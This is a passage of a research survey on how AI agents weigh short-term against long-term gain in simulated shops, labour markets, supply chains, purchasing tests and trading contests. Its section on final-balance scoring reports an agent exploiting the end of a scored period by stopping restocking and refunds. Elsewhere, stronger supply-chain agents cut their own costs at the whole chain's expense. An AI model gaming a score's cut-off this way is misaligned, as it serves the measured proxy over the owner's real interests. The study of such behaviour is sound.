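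GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, finishing with an average of 1,431,425 yuan, but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first at bargaining and avoiding fraud, but in the middle on profit.

These rankings are compatible because final assets are what remains after losses to fraud. Suppose a bold agent spends a million yuan on stock and loses 3% of it to fraud, while a cautious agent spends 200,000 and loses 1%. If goods from honest suppliers sell for 50% more than they cost, the bold agent makes 455,000 yuan and the cautious one makes 97,000. The bold agent loses 15 times as much to fraud but still earns nearly five times the profit. An agent that checks every supplier also has less time to sell. Each simulated day has 600 working minutes, a message to suppliers takes 30 of them, and looking things up takes time too.

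GPT-5.6 Sol's rank could therefore result from expanding quickly, and avoidable mistakes could also contribute. When an agent's working text reaches 120,000 tokens (pieces of words), the software deletes the oldest messages, and the agent keeps only what it has saved from them in up to 20 notes. An agent that fails to record a dishonest supplier may buy from the same one again. The agent may also be using the wrong proxy if it chooses suppliers mainly by their quoted prices.

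Losses per yuan spent would show how much of the ranking comes from scale. Repeat orders from suppliers that had already cheated the agent would suggest that it forgot the fraud. If the agent chose the lowest quote even when given a table of each supplier's fraud record, the low price was probably the cause. The top earner's fraud losses are weak evidence of short-sightedness, because it finished the year with more money than any other model.

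Fan and colleagues also found a more general weakness in 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier. Sixteen of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting lower prices as the year went on. An impatient agent might not bargain for savings on future orders because bargaining takes time now. But an agent that had forgotten the last price would do the same. Showing the agent that price before each order would be a simple way to test which explanation is right. Most of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model Qwen3.8-Max-Preview improved the most over the year.

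### Why a final balance rewards running down the business

The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 warn the agent that only its bank balance after one year counts, and that unrealised profits do not. Cans left in the machine are therefore worth nothing, and so are loyal customers and good relations with suppliers. For an owner who means to continue trading,

owner's gain = final balance + K

where K is the value, on the last day, of everything that will earn money later. The score omits K. An agent can therefore raise its score by doing anything that adds a dollar to the balance, even if it takes ten dollars from K.

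Take a crate of 100 cans that costs $100, in a machine that sells ten cans a day for $2 each. If D days remain, and D is no more than ten, buying the crate changes the final balance by

20D − 100

dollars. This is positive only if more than five days remain. With three days left, the purchase lowers the score by $40, because the agent sells 30 cans and leaves 70 behind. An owner who stayed in business would sell those 70 cans for $140 over the following week. Similarly, a $5 refund that keeps a customer worth $1 of profit a week improves the final balance only if more than five weeks remain.

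An agent that stops restocking and refuses refunds near the end of the scored period may still give every scored day its proper weight. The problem would then be that the designers chose the wrong proxy to score. A myopic agent would neglect stock and refunds all year, while an agent that exploits the score would start to do so only as the end approached. Qwen3.7-Max fits the second pattern, since it stopped filling its store just before the day it mistakenly thought was the last.

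MerchantBench solves part of this problem. After day 365, existing orders continue until customers have paid or received refunds, and money still owed to the store counts towards the score, so agents can't escape the cost of a bad product by selling it in the last week. But the store's rating has no value of its own at the end, so agents still have a reason to let it fall.

A random ending would make it harder to exploit the last days. If a simulation had a 1 in 365 chance of stopping after each day, it would last a year on average, but the agent would never know that the end was near. But the chance of stopping would act like a discount factor of about 0.997 a day, so profit a year away would count for about 37% as much as profit today. Another solution is to let a standard program run each store for three more months after the agent leaves, and add the profit from those months to the agent's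 score.

Short tests make the problem worse. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each start five real businesses, with $1,000 for each business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra won with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude's five businesses made 11 sales in total but lost about $203 each.

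An agent that did nothing would have beaten all three. Most new businesses spend money before they earn any, so 77 hours is too short to tell a good investment from a waste of money. Astra's low spending may have been caution, a response to the scoring period or a lack of good ideas. Running the same businesses for a year would be more informative, especially if some agents knew from the start that they had a year and others expected to stop after 77 hours.

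### Training for later work or bidding for work now

Running a shop involves so many decisions that it is hard to isolate how the agent weighs later profit against present gain. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, reduced the problem to a choice between earning and investing. In each of 100 rounds in their simulated labour market, an agent either bids for jobs or trains. Training closes a tenth of the gap between the agent's skill in one type of task and perfect skill, so a skill of 0.5 would rise to 0.55.

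Better skill leads to better work, which improves the agent's public reputation. The market scores each bid on reputation and price. In the main version,

score = (reputation)^0.6 × (price ÷ client's budget)^−0.4

and some random variation then stands in for clients' personal tastes. If a rival's reputation is 20% higher, an agent has to bid about 24% less to get the same score. Agents that never invest may therefore have to keep cutting their prices.

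Training is more likely to pay for itself when more rounds are left. The most successful model, GPT-OSS-120B, earned $727 over 100 rounds, or about $7 a round. If training costs one round's income, it has to raise income by only about 8 cents a round to pay for itself over the next 90 rounds. With five rounds left, it has to raise income by about $1.45 a round. A patient agent should therefore do most of its training early and stop near the end.

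The eight models, all from 2025, trained in 0% to 13% of rounds. A low training rate alone is weak evidence of myopia, because agents could sometimes learn on the job, and a model that won plenty of work did not need to stop earning to improve. The highest earners were among those that trained least. GPT-OSS-120B trained in 2.9% of rounds and GPT-5, which earned $703, in 1.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained in 13% and earned $494. Llama 4 Maverick never trained and earned only $212, though Chiu and colleagues also found that it failed to bid consistently.

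How much agents invested in training depended on the market's rules. When the researchers revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another, prices fell, and agents trained less than when prices stayed secret. Agents trained more over time when clients paid according to the quality of the work instead of a flat fee, and clients were better served.

This supports the reward view, since the terms of payment affected how much agents invested, but it doesn't rule out myopia. Under a flat fee, skill raises an agent's income only after good work has improved its reputation and brought it more jobs, whereas under quality-based pay, skill raises the fee for the next job. The change therefore rewards quality directly and does so sooner, so even an impatient agent would have more reason to train.

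Chiu and colleagues also tried a prompt that told agents to assess their own skills, consider their rivals and plan ahead. Agents given this prompt won 1.5 times the market share of agents with the same underlying model and standard prompts. The models evidently could plan better than they usually did, but the prompt changed several things at once, so planning may account for only part of the gain. A cleaner test would keep the pay and the prompt fixed and vary only the number of rounds. If agents trained no more in round 5 of 100 than in round 5 of 10, they would probably be ignoring the future. If they trained at the right times but chose the wrong skills, the problem would be execution.

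### A supply chain in which each agent cuts its own costs

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, had agents play the Beer Distribution Game, a long-established management exercise. A retailer orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor, and the distributor from a manufacturer. Customers order a random number of units between 0 and 8 each period, and goods take time to move along the chain. Every agent pays for the stock it holds and for orders it can't fill, and tries to minimise its own total cost over 20 periods.

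The researchers compared simpler models (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1) with stronger reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5) and ran each arrangement 32 times. Orders fluctuated more the further an agent was from the customer, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. When a stronger model replaced a simpler one as wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer, its own costs fell, but the supply chain's total cost rose above the level with simpler models throughout.

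Whether this is a fault depends on whom the agents work for. If four separate firms own the four stages, the stronger agent did what its firm wanted. If one company owns them all, each agent's own cost is a poor measure of the company's cost, and an agent that is better at reducing its own cost can harm the company. The reward view predicts this for better models with a bad goal.

Jiang and colleagues also describe the agents as myopic, because the agents gave too little weight to goods in transit. The researchers estimated how much an agent reduced its next order for each unit in stock and for each unit in transit. The two reductions should be equal, but agents consistently reduced their orders less for goods in transit. Suppose an agent wants 12 units and has 4 in stock and 8 in transit. It needs no more, but if it counts only half of the goods in transit, it will order another 4.

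Ordering too much looks more like an execution error than a preference for present gain. The game charges agents for holding stock and for unfilled orders, and an order placed now arrives too late to change either cost today. An agent that cared only about today's cost would gain nothing by ordering too much. The excess raises the agent's own costs a few periods later, so it more likely miscounted the stock it already had on order.

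When agents shared information, so that each could see stock and unfilled orders at the other stages, the average variance of their orders fell from 39.4 to 20.2 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 31.4 to 13.7 with GPT-5. It also fell with GPT-4.1, from 58.5 to 40.4, but that result was statistically less certain. With shared information, a stronger agent no longer saved money at the chain's expense, and total cost was lowest when four strong agents shared information.

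The agents' goal and the length of the game stayed the same, so a lack of information must have caused much of the harm. Researchers could separate the remaining causes by changing one thing at a time, without sharing information between stages. They could require every agent to minimise the whole chain's cost, and if costs fell, the original goal had caused some of the harm. They could also show each agent a single running total of its goods in stock and in transit, in which case a fall in costs would mean the agents had been miscounting.

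## Whether buying agents pursue price, speed or value

Experiments suggest that few buying agents always choose the cheapest option, unlike the agent in the supplier example. Many take the first acceptable offer, and many pay much more for products with visible signs of quality, such as star ratings. The weight they put on price depends heavily on the model, and even agents told to get the lowest price often fail to. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one-off purchases.

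### A market in which the first offer usually wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which agents act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent receives a request, such as a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The agent searches a directory, messages businesses, receives offers and pays for one. Each business has an agent that knows its menu, prices and amenities. The researchers ran the market with invented contractors and Mexican restaurants, using up to 100 customers and 300 businesses.

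A customer's gain from a purchase, or utility, is

U = V × F − P

Here V is what meeting the need is worth to the customer and P is the price paid. F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for, and 0 if anything is missing. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $10 on average, a customer who pays $8 for a complete order gains $12, and one who pays $8 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they asked for loses $8. The market's consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' gains and losses. The agents' instructions were to meet every requirement at the lowest price, so buying quickly did not count in their favour.

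The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models. When given the three best-matching businesses, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. Going from 3 results to 100 lowered welfare by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 4% with GPT-4o. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

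Agents also chose the first offer to arrive 60% to 100% of the time, and hardly ever the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, although the gap was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors (60% against 13%). The ratio only compares offers by order of arrival, so it doesn't show how much quality an agent would give up for a faster answer. An agent that takes the first of three equally good offers loses nothing.

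When offers differ, stopping early does cost money. Suppose each price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $8 and $12. The first offer then costs $10 on average, while the cheapest of n offers costs

8 + 4 / (n + 1)

dollars on average, or $9 for three offers and about $8.36 for ten. Someone phoning restaurants might reasonably stop after one call, but an agent can usually get two more offers for a few messages.

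The agents seem to choose badly because they don't wait for more offers, rather than because they favour the first search result. In a test with three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position in the search results about equally often. Researchers could check this explanation by delivering all the offers at once. If agents then chose the best offer, a marketplace could fix much of the problem without changing the model.

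### Newer models still stop early

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), the closest later test, had agents built on 2026 models shop in nine simulated online marketplaces. In each task, exactly one product met all the user's requirements and was the best on every preference the user had stated, so the agent never had to trade price against quality. One version of each marketplace presented the products neutrally. The other used eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored placement, claims of scarcity and costs that appear late in the purchase. Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% of the time in the version with sales techniques.

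Sponsored placement worsened agents' choices more than any other single technique. In one experiment, Li and colleagues moved an inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results and changed nothing else. Purchases of it rose from none in 60 runs to 48 in 60. Before the move, agents had looked at the product in 45 of the 60 runs and rejected it every time, so the slot changed how they judged the product as well as whether they noticed it.

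With all eight sales techniques switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 52% of runs at low reasoning effort and 90% at high effort. This improvement disappeared in a catalogue of 2,112 products spread over 88 pages. There, at high effort, the model found the best product in 90% of neutral runs, but in all 50 runs with sales techniques it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best.

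Li and colleagues then made the agent define the user's goal before browsing and check its decision before paying. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the large catalogue rose from zero to 80%. The model could evidently search properly but didn't by default, which fits the execution view. Training may still have produced that default, if it rewarded agents as much for an acceptable purchase as for a better one.

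Training can also remove a similar habit in selling agents. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes an agent selling to three buyers who opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. The untrained agent pursued the highest bidder, who could pay at most $25.40, and never approached another buyer who could have paid $40.11. After reinforcement learning, the agent asked all three for the list price of $34.99 before choosing whom to pursue.

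### What agents pay for ratings, badges and position

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested how agents weigh price against other factors. They showed three models pages of eight similar products, such as staplers or toothpastes, and each model made almost 4,000 choices. They shuffled the products, and at random changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews and added badges. The prompt asked for a good product for a typical person and didn't mention price.

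The researchers fitted a logit model, which turns each product's features into a score and converts the scores into probabilities of purchase. If a model gives an advantage the weight b and gives the logarithm of price the weight −p, the advantage makes up for multiplying the price by

e^(b/p)

For GPT-4.1, an extra tenth of a star has a weight of 0.83 and p is 1.61. A product rated 4.6 could therefore cost 67% more than an otherwise identical one rated 4.5 and still sell equally well. The table gives the price rise that each advantage offsets.

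| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row of the page instead of the bottom | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

These models responded to price. A 1% price rise cut a product's sales by roughly 1.6% to 2.2%, close to estimates for human shoppers. But an agent mainly seeking a low price would not pay almost double for a product because it was higher on the page. GPT-4.1 also failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the saving was small. In a later poster of the same name, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report the same general preferences in newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

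Ratings are more useful than position in the listings because they may predict whether a product will last. An agent that pays more for a higher rating may be trying to get long-run value. But paying 67% more for an extra tenth of a star makes sense only if that tenth predicts far fewer failures, and the agent had no evidence that it did. The rating then becomes another proxy for value and leads the agent to spend too much.

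Allouah and colleagues found that telling agents to prioritise price made them much more sensitive to it and reduced the badge's influence on their choices. Telling them to ignore position did little to reduce its effect.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) found even larger differences among 28 models choosing between real New York hotels, with prices drawn from each hotel's usual range. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. At a price of around $250, models would pay between $68 and $1,071 more for one extra point on a ten-point review scale, with a median of $269. In studies of human travellers, the figure ranged from nothing to about $61. Those studies used different methods, and the models' dollar figures changed a lot with the wording of the prompt, so the size of the gap between models and people is uncertain.

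Within one model family, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 for the extra point, GPT-5.4 Mini $222 and GPT-5.4 Nano $500. Across all the models, however, the more capable ones chose more consistently but did not lean more towards either price or quality. Five small models took the first option 88% to 100% of the time. A firm that switches models may therefore change what its agent buys, even if the instructions stay the same.

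Sellers can also exploit these preferences with a single sentence. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) added claims such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until agents chose it only half the time. At equal prices, agents chose the product with the claim at least 95% of the time for each of six kinds of wording, but the extra price they would pay ranged from 1.6% for the weakest to 21.4% for the strongest. Some of this may be sensible, since a product with 100,000 buyers may well be better than an unknown one, but the agents could not check the claim.

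### Bargaining for a lower price

Agents might prefer quality in those tests because nobody told them that price mattered most. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* removes that explanation. A buyer's agent negotiates for a single product, knows the most its user would pay, and has the job of paying as little as possible. The seller has a secret minimum price, and the agent's score is

(buyer's limit − price paid) / (buyer's limit − seller's minimum)

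If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a price of $96 scores 0.1 because the buyer saves $4 out of a possible $40. Deals almost always closed, but average scores were near zero for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The agents seemed to treat any price within the user's limit as good enough. Advising GPT-5.4 to push for the best outcome raised its score by only 0.12.

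The models scored low for different reasons. GPT-4.1 usually made little effort. The other three bargained diligently in about 90% of tasks and still got poor prices, which looks more like a lack of skill than indifference to price. Microsoft could test this by telling agents that leaving without a deal is acceptable. If prices then fell, the agents had probably been giving too much weight to closing the deal.

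Models also differ in how much they will pay to complete a trade. In the simulated exchange in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), agents could trade at once by accepting the other side's price, or hold out for a better one and risk missing the trade. The larger Gemini model traded when the two sides' prices were still about 50 cents apart on average. The larger GPT model mostly waited until the gap had almost closed.

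Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how AI agents bargain over real goods on behalf of real people. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee received $100 to spend. Their agents negotiated on the company's Slack without asking anyone to approve a deal. Anthropic ran the market four times and carried out the trades from one run, in which Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. That run produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other runs, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model.

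For the same item, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more than Haiku did and saved buyers $2.45, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

Some participants had told their agents to bargain hard, but this made no clear difference. Their goods sold for about $6 more, mostly because they had set higher asking prices. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the gain was about $1 and could easily have been chance. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining did not pay less. The experiment had only 69 participants, too few to rule out a modest effect, but the choice of model clearly mattered more than these instructions.

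People with Haiku, the weaker model, didn't seem to notice that they had done worse. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's deals 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had bought and sold. Some may have had good reason, since the runs produced different goods as well as different prices. The nearly equal fairness ratings are stronger evidence that people missed the price gap. This is a problem for the approval view, because a person who approves one deal at a time has even less to compare it with than these participants did.

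### Dishonest sellers and wasted spending

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave agents real money to buy information for financial decisions. Twelve models paid for data in USDC, a digital currency each unit of which is worth about a dollar, and most purchases cost a few cents or less. The benchmark has 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 research questions that need live market data. Of the payment tasks, 27 test calculation and accounting, 27 test buying within a budget, and 26 involve sellers who overcharge, demand a second payment or deliver the wrong data.

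The three best models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each failed only one of the 80 payment tasks. Scores varied most on the 26 adversarial tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed all of them and GPT-6 Luna passed two. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid every time. Sonnet 5.5 had passed every budget task, so an agent that stays within a budget may still pay a dishonest charge.

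Agents failed 175 of the 960 payment runs. The main fault was paying more than the seller's listed price in 55 of these runs and paying twice in another 55. An agent trying to pay as little as possible would have checked the quote against the listed price. These failures look more like carelessness or trust in the seller than attempts to get a low price.

To estimate waste, Chen and colleagues add what an agent pays for data to the cost of running the model. If the agent fails a payment task, the whole cost counts as waste. A research answer that scores 80 out of 100 wastes 20% of its cost. The waste per $100, with spending split equally between the two kinds of task, is

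W = 50 × (wasted share of payment costs) + 50 × (wasted share of research costs)

Claude Fable 5.2 wasted 2.7% of its payment costs and 39.2% of its research costs, which gives $21.0 wasted per $100, the lowest of any model. GPT-6 Luna wasted the most, at $70.8. The order of the least wasteful models is uncertain because each model attempted each task only once, and Fable's margin of error overlaps those of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

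Most of the waste came from computing costs rather than payments to sellers. Fable spent less than a cent on data for an average research question and $2.20 on running the model, so over $19 of its $21 of waste came from computing costs for research answers that lost marks. Buying the right data did not guarantee a useful answer. On one question, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each spent three cents on three web searches, but Sol scored 100 and Luna scored zero. BlockRun, which produced the benchmark, also runs the service the agents used to reach the models, so an independent repeat would be useful.

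### What one-off purchases cannot show

One of the benchmark's payment tasks shows why repeat dealings matter. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 had each made 12 purchases, at a tenth of a cent apiece, when a seller asked for a second payment for a company filing. Sonnet paid another tenth of a cent and failed the task, having spent 1.3 cents in total. Opus refused, bought the filing from another seller for one cent, and passed, having spent 2.2 cents.

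Sonnet's choice was cheaper by nine-tenths of a cent if the client never deals with that seller again. But if paying encourages the seller to repeat the trick, Opus's refusal saves money once it has prevented more than nine further charges of the same size. The benchmark's rule against duplicate payments may therefore suit a regular customer better than a one-time buyer. The test ends too early to show whether refusing changes the seller's behaviour, or whether Opus would refuse for that reason.

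The other experiments have the same gap. Bansal and colleagues' businesses and customers don't learn from earlier deals, and Microsoft treats every negotiation as a first meeting. In a lasting market, sellers who discovered that an agent always took the first offer could reply faster and raise their prices. An agent that bargained for every cent might save money at first, but suppliers might then serve other customers before it. Fan and colleagues found that most models got no better prices from repeat orders, but this covers only part of the gap because fixed rules set the suppliers' prices.

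Even the prices in Project Deal may be a poor measure of value. One participant asked for a gentle approach because the other traders were colleagues and he didn't want them to think of him as a haggler. If his agent paid $2 too much for a lamp, he may have considered the goodwill worth it. A test of long-run buying would have agents deal with the same sellers for many rounds, with some goods failing weeks after delivery and sellers remembering how each agent had treated them. Researchers could then compare agents that expected one purchase with agents that expected fifty. If both groups treated a good supplier the same way on the first day, the agents expecting fifty purchases would probably be giving the later ones too little weight.

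## Whether trading and treasury agents pursue short-run reward

Most tests of buying agents end at the checkout, but tests of trading agents run for weeks or months and can give the agent a new profit figure every few minutes. An agent that pursued the earliest measurable result would probably trade too often, take quick gains and ignore rare large losses. Language models that trade show some of these habits, and they often earn less than an index fund in rising markets. Poor forecasts and bad timing explain those results at least as well as a short horizon does. In a study of bank payments, an agent was, if anything, too willing to wait.

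### How a trading agent's horizon is set

Developers who train a trading agent by reinforcement learning set its horizon directly. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective as maximising the expected sum of the rewards at each step, weighted by a discount factor γ (gamma) in the same way as the gains in long-run value. The reward is often the return divided by volatility, a measure of how widely returns swing, so that the agent takes smaller positions when markets are volatile.

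The length of a step matters here too, because rewards are discounted per step. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts for half as much as an immediate one. Those 69 steps take more than three months for an agent that acts once per trading day, but about three and a half hours for one that acts every three minutes.

Nobody sets γ for a language model that trades from a prompt, so its horizon has to come from its instructions and the results it sees. In Alpha Arena, a series of public contests run by the start-up Nof1, each model's only goal was to maximise profit. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the software called each model every two to three minutes and showed it the account's return so far and Sharpe ratio (the return above that of a safe investment, divided by volatility).

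Such frequent reports could encourage constant trading, but an agent can still hold a position. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought bitcoin, set a target price and held for almost 16 hours, choosing to keep the position 443 times in a row until the price reached the target.

### Costs and rare losses that a reward leaves out

Suppose one agent buys and sells its whole account every trading day, 250 days a year, and gains 0.06% on an ordinary day before costs. Each day's trading costs 0.04%. About once a year, a sudden market move also costs it 8%. A second agent holds an index fund that returns 8% a year, counting both good and bad days. Ignoring compounding, their expected results are:

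| | Daily trader | Index fund holder |
|---|---|---|
| Gains before costs and the rare loss | 15% | 8% |
| After trading costs | 5% | 8% |
| After the rare loss as well | −3% | 8% |

When the reward leaves out costs and comes from a calm period, the daily trader looks almost twice as good as the holder. A longer horizon would not correct this, because even with γ at 1 the agent would add up 250 misleading rewards and prefer daily trading. This preference looks like impatience, but it results from using the wrong proxy as the reward.

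Short tests often miss rare losses. If the 8% loss has a 0.4% chance of happening on any day, 82% of 50-day tests and 37% of full years will not include one. Dividing the reward by volatility adds to the problem, because a strategy whose returns hardly vary before the loss gets an excellent score.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, found that GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of the tone of news headlines very slightly predicted the next day's share returns. But 82% of the top-rated shares changed every day, so a cost of 0.027% on each purchase or sale would have wiped out the gain.

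Published results often leave out trading costs. According to *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a cost of 0.1% to 0.2% for buying and selling can take 25 to 50 percentage points a year from a system that trades daily. Only two of the systems it surveys, FINSABER and StockBench, explicitly included trading costs. FINSABER, a test covering two decades, re-examined the trading agent FinMem, which had a reported gain of 23.26% on Microsoft shares. With costs included and slightly different dates, the gain became a 22.04% loss. Costs may explain only part of this reversal, because the dates changed too. Trading costs also don't always change how methods rank. An agent in *EvolveTrade* (2026) had the highest returns among language-model methods in three of six tests, and kept its lead in all three after a 0.1% cost.

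### What agents did in live markets

Alpha Arena's first contest lasted 17 days in October and November 2025. Six models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 each and could use leverage, which lets a trader take a position larger than the money they put up. Qwen gained 22.3%, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*, and DeepSeek was the only other model to make a profit. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* lists losses from $3,081 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to $6,267 for GPT-5.

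Nof1 then held four two-week contests in American technology shares. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the eight models together lost about a third of their capital and only six of the 32 results were profitable. In the contest where models knew how their rivals were doing, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and had its best result, while Qwen, given the same prompt, made 1,418.

Trading less does not guarantee better returns, though. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, ten models traded mainly currencies for six weeks from April 2026, and their returns ranged from a 9.9% gain to a 15.1% loss. DeepSeek V3.2 made more than 1,000 trades and lost the most. The three most profitable models each made between 500 and 800 trades. Grok-4.1 Fast made only about 200 and was not among the top three.

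The largest record comes from DX Research Group, a company that runs two trading platforms for agents. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe 3,505 agents that traded speculative digital tokens with users' real money for 21 days. Each swap cost 2.3%, so buying and then selling a token cost about 4.6%. The median account lost about half its value, and 16% of accounts made a profit.

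On the second platform, hundreds of agents traded cryptocurrency derivatives from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. They lost $217,000 in about seven weeks. Over-trading explains only part of this, because they would have lost $148,000 even without fees. Of 6,400 closed positions, 205 (3.2%) ended in liquidation, meaning that the platform closed them because losses had nearly used up the deposit. These positions accounted for 74% of gross losses. The agents' median leverage was five times their stake in both calm and volatile markets. An agent rewarded for return divided by volatility would have had a reason to borrow less in volatile markets.

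Positions held for less than an hour had a median loss of 0.15%, while those held for more than a day had a median gain of 0.23%. These figures don't by themselves show that holding longer improves returns, because holding time is partly a result of how the trade went. A badly losing position, for example, may be liquidated within minutes. A comparison with human traders on the exchange is more informative. Both groups held positions for about two hours, but the agents made money on 41% of their trades and the people on 50%, a gap that haste alone can't explain.

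The agents also did not reliably take quick profits. About 43% of their positions could have shown a gain of at least 3% at some point in the first 24 hours, and almost half of those closed at a loss. An agent that cared mainly about immediate profit would presumably have taken more of those gains.

### Results against simply holding the market

Agents have done well in some tests. In the four months covered by *StockBench* (2025), most models beat a buy-and-hold portfolio, which returned 0.4%, and several gained more than 2%. The buy-and-hold portfolio fell 15.2% from its peak, while the best agents' portfolios fell about 11% to 14%.

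*OpenPM* (2026) let models adjust a portfolio on 44 days and charged them for trading. After costs, Claude Opus made 13.7% and DeepSeek 9.7%, against 5.8% for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. GPT-4o mini and Qwen traded much more, with a total volume of more than 40 times the portfolio's value. Trading costs reduced their returns by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points, which left them behind SPY. GPT-5 traded least but made only 4.2%. Opus made 10.8% when it chose a portfolio once and held it, so daily trading may have helped, but each figure comes from a single run.

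*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models trade at live prices for 50 days. All of them gained between 1.8% and 6.3% on American shares. However, the paper compares the models with one another rather than with an index fund, and its formula for portfolio value does not deduct trading costs. The models also bet on events such as elections and interest-rate changes on the prediction market Polymarket, where only four made money.

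Yu and colleagues also tested whether quick reactions mattered by calculating what each agent would have earned if its decisions had taken effect days late. For shares, a two-day delay raised returns by only 0.03 points, so the agents gained little from making decisions every day.

Wang provides the most detailed comparison. Six models traded shares in 56 large American companies over three past periods, making decisions every fifth trading day and facing realistic costs. The software showed the models each headline only after it was published. In the runs below, it also hid names and dates to make it harder for the models to use what they remembered.

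| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026, to 11 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPY | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |
| Models' average returns, lowest to highest | +0.9% to +25.4% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −0.6% to +8.1% |
| A simple trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |
| Agents' average share of money in stocks | 49% | 44% | 57% |

The agents did better than SPY in the falling market mainly because they held so much cash. To separate such effects from skill in choosing shares, Wang used a standard model:

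return above cash = α + β × (market's return above cash) + effects of company size, growth and momentum + noise

Beta (β) measures how much of the market's movement the agent took on. Alpha (α) is the remaining return, which can be attributed to skill. Alpha averaged −2.3% a year and was not significantly different from zero in any of 91 runs. Wang's result also suggests another reading of StockBench, since an agent with half its money in cash would have smaller falls even if it had no skill at avoiding them.

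The agents timed the market poorly in 2020. They had 69% of their money in stocks when the market peaked in February, 14% at its lowest point in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. Their selling suggests a short horizon, because someone saving for 20 years would rarely want to sell after a crash. But the prompt didn't specify a trading style, and an owner who needed the money within a month might have approved of the sales.

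Individual sales are just as hard to interpret. Shares the agents sold beat SPY by 0.32% over the next five days. The agents tended to sell the shares furthest below their highs of the past year, whereas impatient traders often sell winners to secure a gain. The agents seem to have reacted to recent losses or expected the falls to continue.

The agents were also cautious about borrowing. In a separate experiment, three models could take positions worth up to twice their money, but none did. In the Alpha Arena contest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 20-fold leverage on its bitcoin trade. The contest's instruction to maximise profit may not explain the difference, because the models and markets also differed. Still, the results suggest that seeking quick, risky gains is not a fixed trait of language models.

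### Why a few weeks of returns prove little

With about a year of daily returns, Wang's estimate of an agent's alpha had a typical standard error of 7.2 percentage points a year. The error shrinks with the square root of the length of the test:

standard error = 7.2 / √(years)

A 50-day test lasts a fifth of a year, which gives a standard error of about 16 points. An agent that really could beat the market by 5 points a year, an excellent result for a professional investor, would need more than eight years of trading for that margin to be twice the standard error.

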